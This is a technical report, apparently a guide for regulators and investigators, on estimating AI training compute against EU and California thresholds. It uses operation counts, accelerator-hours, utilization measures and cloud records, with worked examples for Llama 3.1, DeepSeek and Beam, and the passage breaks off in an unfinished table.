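A detailed count leaves out the input embedding table and adds attention. Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens for nearly all of the run, then extended them to 131,072 in a final stage of about 800 billion tokens. The table's figures include those 800 billion tokens in the 15.6 trillion total and are based on the full sequence length throughout the final stage.

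| Part of the computation | Operations per token | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403.7 billion working parameters, × 6 | 2.42 × 10^12 | 15.6 trillion | 3.78 × 10^25 |
| Attention at 8,192 tokens | 1.01 × 10^11 | 14.8 trillion | 0.15 × 10^25 |
| Attention at 131,072 tokens | 1.62 × 10^12 | 0.8 trillion | 0.13 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | | | **4.06 × 10^25** |

Erben and colleagues also report 4.06 × 10^25 operations from a detailed calculation, but they don't show the steps. They say this differs from the simple formula's result by about 6%, which is correct as a percentage of the larger figure, but the difference is about 7% of the smaller one. The final stage had only 5% of the tokens but accounts for almost half of the attention operations.

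The detailed count is also uncertain. Meta lengthened the sequences in six steps and blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence, and both reduce the operations required. Counting attention to later tokens would raise the total to 4.3 × 10^25. Adding the 800 billion tokens to the 15.6 trillion would also raise it to that figure. They may be additional, because one passage in Meta's paper says the long-sequence stage came after the 15.6 trillion. In every version of the count, Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

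Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula for most training stages. They recommend a detailed count when the formula's result doesn't match the hardware records, or when a developer trains mainly on sequences longer than 100,000 tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its internal networks, or experts, for each token, so N is the number of active parameters.

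The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% below the EU threshold. Using total parameters by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 33 times as high and above both the EU and California thresholds.

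Rounding in the published figures can't account for the 3% shortfall from 10^25, since 49.5 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would still give only 9.95 × 10^24. But the formula covers only pretraining and leaves out attention. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, using an extra module on top of the 61 ordinary layers. If the 49 billion parameters don't include that module, counting it could add a percent or two to the total. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained separate models for fields such as mathematics and coding and distilled them into the final one. Training the final model on about one trillion more tokens would be enough to cross 10^25.

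The usual attention formula would overstate the attention operations in this model, because DeepSeek compresses earlier tokens and attends to only some of them. An investigator would need a count based on the design of each layer. DeepSeek's charts of operations per token can't replace that count, because they show operations for running the model rather than training it, and they discount arithmetic in shorter number formats. The chart in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter, while the EU rule counts all three equally.

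A model can have more than one figure for active parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion per token when it processes a prompt and 16 billion when it generates text, because most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the network. Training on text requires predicting the next token at every position, so 16 billion is probably the right figure to use. With 45 trillion tokens, that gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the lower figure would halve the total. The model also stores 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which, like an input embedding, add very little arithmetic.

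### Frozen parameters

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving its parameters unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen matrix still takes part in the forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter per token. It usually also has to pass information about the loss back to trainable parts below it, which takes another 2. It skips only the calculation of its own updates. The cost therefore falls from 6 to 4, and Erben and colleagues give a formula that amounts to:

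C ≈ (4 × all active parameters + 2 × trainable parameters) × D

In its speech experiments with Llama 3, Meta trained a speech encoder and an adapter that fed their output into a frozen language model. If that model has 405 billion parameters, it needs about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per token, instead of the 2.4 × 10^12 it would need if it were also being trained.

Each frozen parameter requires only 2 operations per token if nothing below the frozen part is trainable, because the backward pass can stop before reaching it. This happens, for example, when a developer freezes the first 100 layers of a model and trains only the last 26. The correction matters most for companies that modify somebody else's model, since they often train only a small set of added parameters. Using 6ND would overstate their compute by about half if the backward pass has to run through the frozen part, and by up to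 a factor of three if it can stop before it.

### Images and audio

Models that handle images or sound usually have a separate encoder, which converts the input into something the language model can process like text. The encoder needs its own N and D, because it may process more positions than the language model receives.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the encoder divides an image into a grid, and the system combines each block of nine positions into one image token. The encoder therefore processes nine positions for every image token in the language model. Training a 1-billion-parameter encoder would take 5.4 × 10^10 operations per image token, more than half of the 9.6 × 10^10 for the language model's 16 billion active parameters. An investigator who had only the number of image tokens would miss the encoder's ninefold work.

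Older image models often use convolution, which slides a small filter across the image and reuses the same parameters at every position. The forward pass then takes about two operations per connection, and there can be far more connections than parameters. In an example from Epoch AI's guide, 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 numbers produce output at 200 × 200 positions, which takes 2 × 125 × 16 × 40,000, or 1.6 × 10^8 operations. The guide gives about 10^12, which is 6,400 times too high, because the example squares the dimensions of the image instead of those of the filter. The guide's table has the correct formula, but the table in *Estimation* has the same mistake as the example.

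### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating each token of an attempt takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations. Training on a token takes the usual 6N:

C ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

A hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters and is pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has the model generate 5 trillion tokens and trains on all of them once. Generation takes 10^24 FLOP and training takes 3 × 10^24. Together they add 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22% of the pretraining compute.

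The two token counts can differ a lot. If the developer trains on only 1 trillion of the 5 trillion tokens generated, reinforcement learning adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 9%. Using all 5 trillion for two rounds of updates raises that to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 39%. Many methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each attempt to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. This takes another 2N FLOP per token, which Erben and colleagues include in their count.

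The tokens a model reads are easy to overlook. A model learning to write software may read long files and error messages between its own short replies. It processes that material while generating an attempt, and again while training on that attempt. If the invented model reads two tokens for each one it writes, it processes 15 trillion tokens, but a log of generated tokens would list only 5 trillion. Reinforcement learning then takes a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, two-thirds of the pretraining compute. The true figure may be lower if several attempts start from the same material and the developer stores the result of reading it.

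### Records of parameters and tokens

An investigator can check the parameter count against the finished model, but not the token count, because the weights are the same size whether the developer trained them on one trillion tokens or thirty trillion.

| Input | Where to find it | Can the finished model confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Configuration file, weights | Yes, by adding up the sizes of the matrices |
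| Active parameters | Configuration file, model code | Mostly, from the matrices and the number of experts used per token |
| Frozen parameters | Training code and settings | No, but checkpoints from before and after a stage show which parameters changed |
| Sequence lengths | Training settings, data-loader logs | No |
| Pretraining tokens | Data-loader counts, batch sizes and step logs, checkpoints | No |
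| Reinforcement learning tokens | Generation logs, training logs | No |

The configuration file is a short text file that software needs to load the model. It lists the number of layers, the width, the vocabulary size and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's file shows the 61 layers and the extra prediction module, according to SemiAnalysis. The investigator also has to check that the file belongs to the right version, because the figures for one version may not apply to another. SemiAnalysis notes that DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the preview and 1.7 trillion for the August release.

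The best record of the number of training tokens is the running count kept by the data loader, the program that feeds batches to the model. Without it, an investigator can multiply the number of training steps by the tokens per batch. Checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, usually include the step number, but the batch size may have changed during the run. Meta started Llama 3.1 405B at 4 million tokens per batch, soon moved to 8 million, and went to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Its learning rate schedule covered 1.2 million steps. Multiplying that by the final batch size gives 19.2 trillion tokens, 23% above the published 15.6 trillion. Using the actual batch sizes gives 16.3 trillion. The remaining 5% difference may only reflect a gap between the steps Meta planned and the steps it ran, which is a reason to use the logs instead of the schedule.

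Restarts can also distort the count. If a run fails and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, the logs may list the same steps twice. The step numbers and times in successive checkpoints help identify these repeats. Whether the lost work counts depends on the rule for discarded branches.

Some developers publish enough for an outsider to repeat much of this work. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 billion active parameters whose developers released the weights, training settings, data mixtures and code. Most companies with models near the thresholds release much less, so an outsider can only infer total compute from the model's performance. Epoch AI does this by fitting curves to the benchmark scores of models with known compute and finding where the other model falls on them. This approach assumes that the developer was about as efficient as its competitors,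 so a developer with better data or methods would appear to have used more compute than it did.

A false token count is harder to detect than a false parameter count. If a developer understated the token count by half, an investigator could not tell from the finished model and would have to look for evidence of the missing tokens in other records, such as the hours the chips ran.

### Software FLOP counters

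Several programs count a model's operations automatically. The simplest kind takes the model's code and a sample input, then adds up the operations each layer needs for one forward pass. An investigator multiplies the result by three to include the backward pass, and by the number of inputs processed. Profilers instead record operations while the model runs. Erben and colleagues suggest such tools for complex architectures, where it's hard to work out by hand which parameters each token uses.

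The researcher Marius Hobbhahn compared five of these tools on 13 image-recognition networks. Four counted only the forward pass, and their results largely agreed once he adjusted for whether each tool counted a multiplication and addition as one operation or two. The fifth, a profiler based on Nvidia's software, was supposed to count the backward pass as well, but it missed some operations and counted others more than once, including one in the VGG13 network that it counted 16 times. Its totals also didn't grow in proportion to the number of images, although each image needs the same amount of computation.

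After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, the backward pass took close to twice as many operations as the forward pass in most networks, which supports the factor of three. His tests used older networks on a single chip, and later versions of the tools may not have these faults. The checks he used still work on a language model. Doubling the number of sequences should double the count, and a forward pass should take about 2N operations per token plus attention. A result near N usually means the program counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation.

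A profiler that records the whole training step also counts activation recomputation, which developers don't have to include when reporting compute for legal purposes. For a model that recomputes all its activations, a correct reading would be close to 8N per token, and a developer that used it unadjusted would report a third more training compute than required.

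## Accelerator-hours, peak speed and utilization

An investigator without a reliable token count can start from the chips instead. The European Commission's guidelines give a formula for this accelerator-hour estimate:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips (not parameters), L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilization, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved. N × L equals the accelerator-hours multiplied by 3,600.

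If the number of chips changes during a run, the investigator applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Suppose a developer uses 8,000 Nvidia H100s for 20 days and then 16,000 for another 40 days. An H100 has a 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s). At 40% utilization, the first period comes to 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the second to 2.19 × 10^25, for a total of 2.73 × 10^25. Assuming 16,000 chips for all 60 days would give a total 20% too high.

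For a cluster with several kinds of chip, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. This is exact only if every kind reaches the same utilization. With equal numbers of H100s at 40% and older A100s at 50%, multiplying average peak speed by average utilization gives a total about 6% too high. Calculating the compute for each kind separately is safer.

### What the scheduler log includes

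Large clusters run a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines. Its log normally lists when each job started and ended, which machines it occupied and whether it failed. Multiplying each job's chip count by its length in hours and adding the results for all jobs in the run gives the accelerator-hours. This total includes time when a job held its chips but was not training.

On a large run, some of that time is always unproductive. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, and 419 of them were unexpected. The chips work on each step together, so one faulty chip can stop thousands of others. The job then has to restart, load the last checkpoint and repeat any steps completed since it was saved. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

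Startup and waiting add hours to the log but almost no operations. Chips perform repeated steps at full speed, so the investigator has to subtract the hours spent on those steps if the counting rule excludes discarded work. Idle spare machines may appear in the cluster's reservation records but not in the job's log, so the two records can give different values for N.

L and U have to cover the same time. The Commission defines U as the average over the whole duration of use, but developers often publish utilization only for steps that ran normally. If that figure is 41% and the job trained for 90% of its logged hours, U over all the logged hours is about 37%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, reports pretraining utilization of 21% when the run was steady and 18% when the average included the warm-up after restarts. Using 21% with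 all the hours would overstate total compute by about a sixth.

Some measurement tools leave out even more time. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training infrastructure, calculates utilization on Google's TPUs only over the periods when the chip was performing the model's operations. Waiting time between those periods doesn't lower the result, so multiplying it by the hours in a scheduler log would overstate the run's compute.

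Complete logs are hard to handle on the largest clusters. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips, average utilization and total runtime instead of a log for every chip. Those figures are enough for the calculation, but they don't show which jobs the developer included. A list of jobs, with the chips and hours for each, would be short enough to check and let an auditor look for missing jobs.

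### Which peak speed applies

Peak speed depends on both the chip and the number format. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., Nvidia, 2026) explains how to calculate it. An H100 has 132 processing units, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 16-bit precision, and it runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives a peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The 8-bit peak is twice as high. Nvidia's newer GB200 has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

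It is easy to use the wrong specification in this calculation. Most of an H100 can run at 1.98 billion cycles per second, but the units that multiply matrices in 16-bit and 8-bit formats cannot run that fast. Using the faster clock would give 1,070 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high. Nvidia's data sheets also list a peak twice as high for sparse models, in which half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training does not use this feature, so the lower, dense figure applies.

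No training run reaches its chips' peak speed. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and they slow down to limit heat and power use. When Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy with one large matrix multiplication, its clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, 74% of the maximum. Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat.

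H × U is the speed a chip achieved, so the choice of peak doesn't affect the result as long as the developer used the same peak to calculate U. An investigator who can get the achieved speed doesn't need the peak. Meta, for example, reports an achieved speed of 400 TFLOP/s per chip as well as a utilization of 41% for its main configuration.

### MFU, HFU and busy time

Three different measurements go by the name of utilization. The one the formula needs is usually model FLOP utilization (MFU), which counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires:

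MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) has the same denominator as MFU but counts every operation the chips executed. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) explains that MFU's operation count depends only on the model, while HFU's also depends on how the developer ran it. The two counts differ mainly because HFU includes activation recomputation.

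With full recomputation, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the 6 needed without it, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. A run with an MFU of 40% would have an HFU of 53%. If an investigator used the HFU and got 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total under the EU rule, which excludes recomputation, would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

But many developers repeat only some of the work. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* describes a selective method that recomputes parts of the attention calculation. On a trillion-parameter model, this method gave an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%. Taking a quarter off that run's total would introduce a much larger error than the one it corrected. Meta used no recomputation when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192-token sequences. The training configuration normally shows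 which setting a developer used.

The third measurement is busy time. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays it as "GPU utilization", the percentage of time the chip was running any program. A chip counts as busy even if most of its arithmetic units are idle, so busy time isn't a share of peak speed and can be close to 100% when MFU is 30%. The Commission's guidelines define U as "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measurement to use. A provider that used a 98% busy-time reading as U when MFU was 40% would overstate its training compute by a factor of almost 2.5. Busy time can still help show when a job was running.

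Pedersen and colleagues propose a better hardware-based estimate of utilization, which multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. It requires no knowledge of the model. In tests on thousands of matrix multiplications, the estimate typically differed from the true utilization by 1–3 percentage points, and it was usually too high because chips pad matrices to fit fixed sizes. The estimate counts all matrix operations, including recomputation, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU.

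Such readings can expose mistakes in a reported MFU. One job on 288 chips at Nvidia had a reported MFU of 54%, apparently making it one of the company's most efficient, but the hardware reading was 26%. The training software had counted operations as if the model's experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, when the model first compressed those lists to 512. With the correct operation count, MFU was 18%. Using the original figure would have produced an estimate three times the actual training compute.

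Developers also count attention operations differently. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the formula from Google's PaLM model as including attention to later tokens. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B use 2.17 × 10^16 operations per 8,192-token sequence, which is 9% more than 6 operations per parameter per token. An MFU based on Nvidia's count would be 9% higher for a run of the same speed.

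### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12, or 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta's reported total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is 34.6% of that, which is lower than any utilization figure in its paper (43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% for training on sequences of 131,072 tokens).

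| Utilization | Source of the figure | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Reported MFU on 16,384 chips | 4.50 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 37% | The same, with 10% of the time lost | 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 34.6% | Calculated backward from the reported total | 3.80 × 10^25 FLOP |

Using 41% for every hour gives a total 18% above Meta's. Lost time explains part of the gap, since Meta says only that it trained for more than 90% of the time. Attention, which the simple operation count leaves out, may explain another part. The middle row, which assumes 10% lost time, nearly matches the more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. This is partly luck, because 10% is the most time Meta could have lost by its own description. Erben and colleagues cite a much lower estimate, that chip failures reduced utilization by about 1%. The hours on the model card may also include work other than pretraining.

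The differences between the three totals don't affect whether the run exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since all three are about four times that figure. For a run near the threshold, an 18% difference could change the result.

The same model card gives 39.3 million H100-hours for the three Llama 3.1 models together, which is easy to mistake for the 405B model's hours alone. Dividing the 405B model's operations by the capacity of all those hours would give a utilization of 27%, and multiplying that capacity by Meta's 41% utilization would give 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

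### DeepSeek-V3 and the 8-bit peak

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million accelerator-hours on H800s, a version of the H100. The operation count is 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

In that time, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at their 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so the implied utilization is about 35%. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so the same performance gives a utilization of about 17% when measured against it.

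DeepSeek later published its own measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that each chip achieved 385 TFLOP/s, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak, excluding attention to later tokens, which the model cannot use. Including it gives 432 TFLOP/s, or 43.7%. The paper also puts training compute at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. For 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and multiplying the accelerator-hours by 385 TFLOP/s gives the same result.

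The match is closer than for Llama, probably because DeepSeek's published hours leave out lost time. The company says each trillion tokens took 180,000 hours, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million. This suggests DeepSeek multiplied a training speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up a scheduler log. If so, the actual log would show more hours, and an investigator using it would have to pair those hours with a lower utilization.

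The choice of peak is harder for DeepSeek-V3 because the model used more than one number format. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), most matrix multiplications ran in 8-bit numbers, while attention, the output layer and several smaller parts kept a longer format. An investigator who learned that training was "in 8-bit" might multiply the 8-bit peak by the published 38.9% and get 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct total. Both totals are below the EU threshold, but if the run had used twice as many accelerator-hours, the correct total would still be below it and the wrong one well above it.

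Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak for runs that mix formats:

Effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak speed in that format)

If 80% of a run's operations on an H100 used 8-bit numbers and 20% used 16-bit numbers, its effective peak would be about 1,650 TFLOP/s. An average of the two peaks weighted by share of operations would be 8% too high, because the slower operations take up a larger share of the time.

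MFU can change even when a run's speed stays about the same. To find faults, engineers on an Nvidia run with 6,144 GB200s sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers only. The chips performed about as many operations per second as before, but MFU rose because its denominator, the chips' peak speed, is lower for 16-bit numbers.

When work in several formats shares the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format, because they consider an overestimate the safer error. Whether the rule is safe depends on where the utilization figure comes from. With DeepSeek's published MFU, it would double the total, far outside the EU's 30% margin. *CCL-Bench 1.0* avoids the problem by always calculating MFU against the 16-bit peak, whatever format the developer used. An investigator can use any of these conventions, but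 has to find out which one the developer followed.

### Utilization figures from 2025 and 2026

Outside analysts usually have to assume a utilization. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%. The European Commission assumes 50% in its two worked examples of the hardware method, but recent measurements are often lower.

| Training | Chips | MFU | Source |
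|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | H800 | 38.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| 608 research jobs at Nvidia, average | H100 | 25.1% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Beam, pretraining | B300 | 21%, or 18% including warm-up after restarts | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam, midtraining | B300 | 13.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The research jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35% MFU, while those on 5,888 chips, the largest group, averaged under 14%. In a separate two-week review of Nvidia's internal clusters, MFU averaged about 20%, and only a fifth of the workloads had MFU data. Many of these jobs were probably experiments that nobody had tuned for efficiency, so they are a poor guide to utilization in a company's most expensive run.

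Beam is more relevant because it is a finished model from a commercial developer. Its figures exclude recomputation, so they are the right kind for the EU rule. The B300 is one of Nvidia's newer chips, and low utilization may be common on such chips if their arithmetic speed has grown faster than the speed at which data reaches them. One model is not enough to establish that, but 50% utilization would be a poor assumption, since it would overstate Beam's pretraining compute by a factor of 2.8. Midtraining, a later stage with selected data and longer texts, needs its own figure.

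The assumed utilization can decide whether a model's total exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models. One of the Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 A100-hours. At 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilization, the total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, but any utilization below about 46% would put it under the criterion. The other example, a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, is much less sensitive to the assumption. The Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and utilization would have to be below 8% to bring the total under 10^23.

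### Reinforcement learning

Utilization during pretraining is a bad guide to utilization during reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text. A model generates each attempt one token at a time, and the chips read parameters from memory for every new token, so they spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that this leaves most of a chip's computing capacity idle.

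In one of its speed tests, four chips running Beam in a 4-bit format each produced 457 tokens per second. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so generating those tokens took about 21 TFLOP/s per chip, less than 1% of a GB200's 16-bit peak. The test simulated serving users, and the calculation leaves out prompt processing. During training, a developer can raise utilization by grouping more attempts together, but it would probably still be well below that of pretraining.

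Reinforcement learning also takes more accelerator-hours for the same number of operations if chips wait for the slowest attempts to finish. In Beam's reinforcement learning, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour, and roughly one training step in five included an attempt that had lasted over six hours. Reflection avoided the wait by generating new attempts while training continued.

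Suppose a developer logged 10 million GB200-hours of generation. That would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at a pretraining utilization of 20%, but only 1.8 × 10^24 at 2%. The investigator therefore needs separate hours and utilization for the chips that generate attempts and those that update the model. If the developer also logged the tokens, counting operations from them is likely to be more accurate.

Some shortcuts make the compute used for generation harder to count by either method. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. In Beam's tests, the main model checked eight positions for about every 4.4 tokens it kept. If a developer used this method during reinforcement learning, the chips would perform nearly twice as many operations as you would estimate from the number of finished tokens. The EU guidelines don't mention rejected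 drafts, but they would count by analogy with discarded synthetic data.

### Choosing between the two methods

Erben and colleagues recommend the accelerator-hour estimate as the main method for regulation. It is simple and works the same way for any training technique. For AlphaGo Zero, chip records would include the search that used most of the compute, whereas an operation count needs a separate formula for it. The method also reveals less about a developer's business, since developers tend to be more secretive about their model designs and datasets than about utilization.

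Epoch AI prefers the operation count for its database whenever it has enough information, because an accelerator-hour estimate usually requires a guess about utilization. Developers may also not report the number format. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for one week on one V100 chip, but not the format or whether they used the chip's matrix units. Epoch AI says these missing details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

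The disagreement arises partly because estimators have different information. Epoch AI works from public information, while a regulator can demand the utilization logs and so doesn't have to guess utilization. But developers normally calculate MFU from the model's operations per token and the number of tokens processed per second. Multiplying that MFU by peak speed and time gives the same operation count, including any mistakes in it. If a developer has miscounted its active parameters, both methods will give the same wrong answer. Hardware readings like the one Pedersen and colleagues propose avoid this problem, though they include recomputation.

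The counting rule matters more than either side's general argument. Erben and colleagues' recommendation depends on the rule not excluding particular techniques, because chip records can't separate them. The records also miss work done on another company's chips, such as generating synthetic data that the developer buys from a model provider. The European Commission's final rule excludes several activities, so by Erben and colleagues' reasoning, an accelerator-hour estimate is poorly suited to the EU threshold unless the developer kept those activities separate.

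A developer with complete token logs should therefore base its EU figure on the operation count. The accelerator-hour estimate is better when token records are missing, or when a training method is so unusual that no reliable formula exists. It can also reveal work that a developer left out of its count, because the chips' hours still appear in the scheduler log. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 for 23 models whose developers published enough for both methods, which is more than the EU's margin allows.

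Erben and colleagues suggest running counted and uncounted work on separate hardware so that chip records can be used under a rule that excludes some work. They acknowledge that this could slow training by adding communication between machines. Labeling each job in the scheduler log would be much less burdensome, and would be enough for work that already runs as separate jobs, such as evaluations or training a reward model. It would not help with activation recomputation, because that happens inside the training job.

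## Cloud invoices and chip inventories

An accelerator-hour estimate relies on the developer's scheduler logs. If those are missing, or an investigator doubts them, the companies that sold or rented out the chips have their own records. A cloud invoice shows how much chip time the developer paid for, and an inventory shows how many chips it had, but neither shows what the chips computed. A developer uses the same chips for experiments, for training other models and for answering customers' questions, so converting all the chip time into FLOP gives an upper limit on the training compute of any one model.

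The limit holds only if it covers every chip the developer could have used. If the developer rented from two cloud providers and the investigator knows about only one, the calculated limit may be lower than the true total.

### What cloud providers record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, lists the records that providers could contribute. It is based partly on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies.

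| Record | Do providers have it? | What it helps establish | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, network setup | Yes, to set up the machines | The largest job the customer could run | Very hard or impossible |
| Hours in use | Yes, for billing | Accelerator-hours | Very hard or impossible |
| Power draw | Some do | How hard the chips worked | Yes, with a substantial loss of efficiency |
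| Network traffic between servers | Some do | Which machines worked together | Yes, possibly with a substantial loss |
| Share of each chip's cores and memory bandwidth in use | Some do | Utilization, and whether the job looks like training | Yes, with a substantial loss |
| Operations counted by number format | Rarely | Operations executed | Yes, with a moderate loss |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Which model the customer trained | Unclear |

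The first two rows are enough to calculate an upper limit on the run's compute. The provider adds up the peak speeds of the chips a customer rented, then multiplies the total by the time they were available and an assumed utilization. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls the result a compute budget, which the customer can use for one large training run, several small ones or serving a finished model. Measured utilization makes the figure more precise, but it is still an upper limit because some of the operations may not have been part of the run.

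The data in the last few rows is harder to get. Some customers rent "bare-metal" machines and control all the software on them, so the provider can't easily read the chips' internal counters. Providers also don't normally look at a customer's code or data without permission, a legal order or a fault to repair.

Network records can tighten the limit. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so two groups of machines with no fast connection between them probably didn't work on the same step. The developer could still have trained the model on one group, then moved a checkpoint and continued training on the other. Providers' records of data entering and leaving a cluster may reveal such a transfer.

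A provider may also be able to tell training from other work without seeing the code. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, communicates in a regular pattern, and exchanges little data with the internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes an experiment in which software trained on measurements from over 3,000 jobs identified which of ten designs an AI workload used with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and no customer was trying to hide anything. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

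The paper's example shows why an investigator should redo such calculations. In it, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. But the H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so at that utilization those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. About 38,000 would be enough, so a provider that looked only for customers with 60,000 chips would miss some runs above California's threshold.

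### Where provider records run out

Erben and colleagues think verification through cloud providers is technically feasible because providers already collect much of the data. They see the law as a bigger obstacle, since about 75% of data centers are outside Europe and the EU would have to enforce its rules abroad or rely on other governments. They suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof of its own figures.

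A developer can also split its work among several providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that this is a poor way to evade a threshold set just above the compute used for today's largest models, because the next generation would need about ten times as much. A developer would have to find more than ten large providers to keep its use of each one below the threshold. That argument is about whether any single provider would notice. An investigator who wants the total could miss part of it even with two providers, if only one submits its records.

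When a developer runs its own data centers, there is no independent invoice, because the same company uses the chips and keeps the records. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that regulators may need whistleblower schemes or direct inspections in these cases. Google and Meta mostly own the chips they use, so this problem affects some of the largest developers.

### Converting a bill into FLOP

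An itemized invoice lists the hours, and an investigator can put them straight into the accelerator-hour formula. Often only the amount of money is known, from financial accounts, a stock-market prospectus or a press report. The conversion then needs a price:

C ≈ (bill ÷ price per accelerator-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. At $2.74 an hour, that costs about $19 million, which is at the low end of the "tens of millions of euros" that the European Commission gave in early 2025.

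The $2.74 comes from an index of completed H100 rentals on October 16, 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares it with a median advertised price of $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. The samples differ in coverage, so the gap reflects more than negotiated discounts. An investigator has to choose one of the two prices or use a range. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for H800s when they estimated what two Chinese developers had spent on training.

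For a developer near the EU's systemic-risk threshold, whether the compute estimate falls above or below the line can depend on the price assumed per GPU-hour. The table converts a hypothetical $22 million bill into compute, assuming it was spent entirely on H100s running at 40% utilization.

| Price per hour | Source of the price | Accelerator-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
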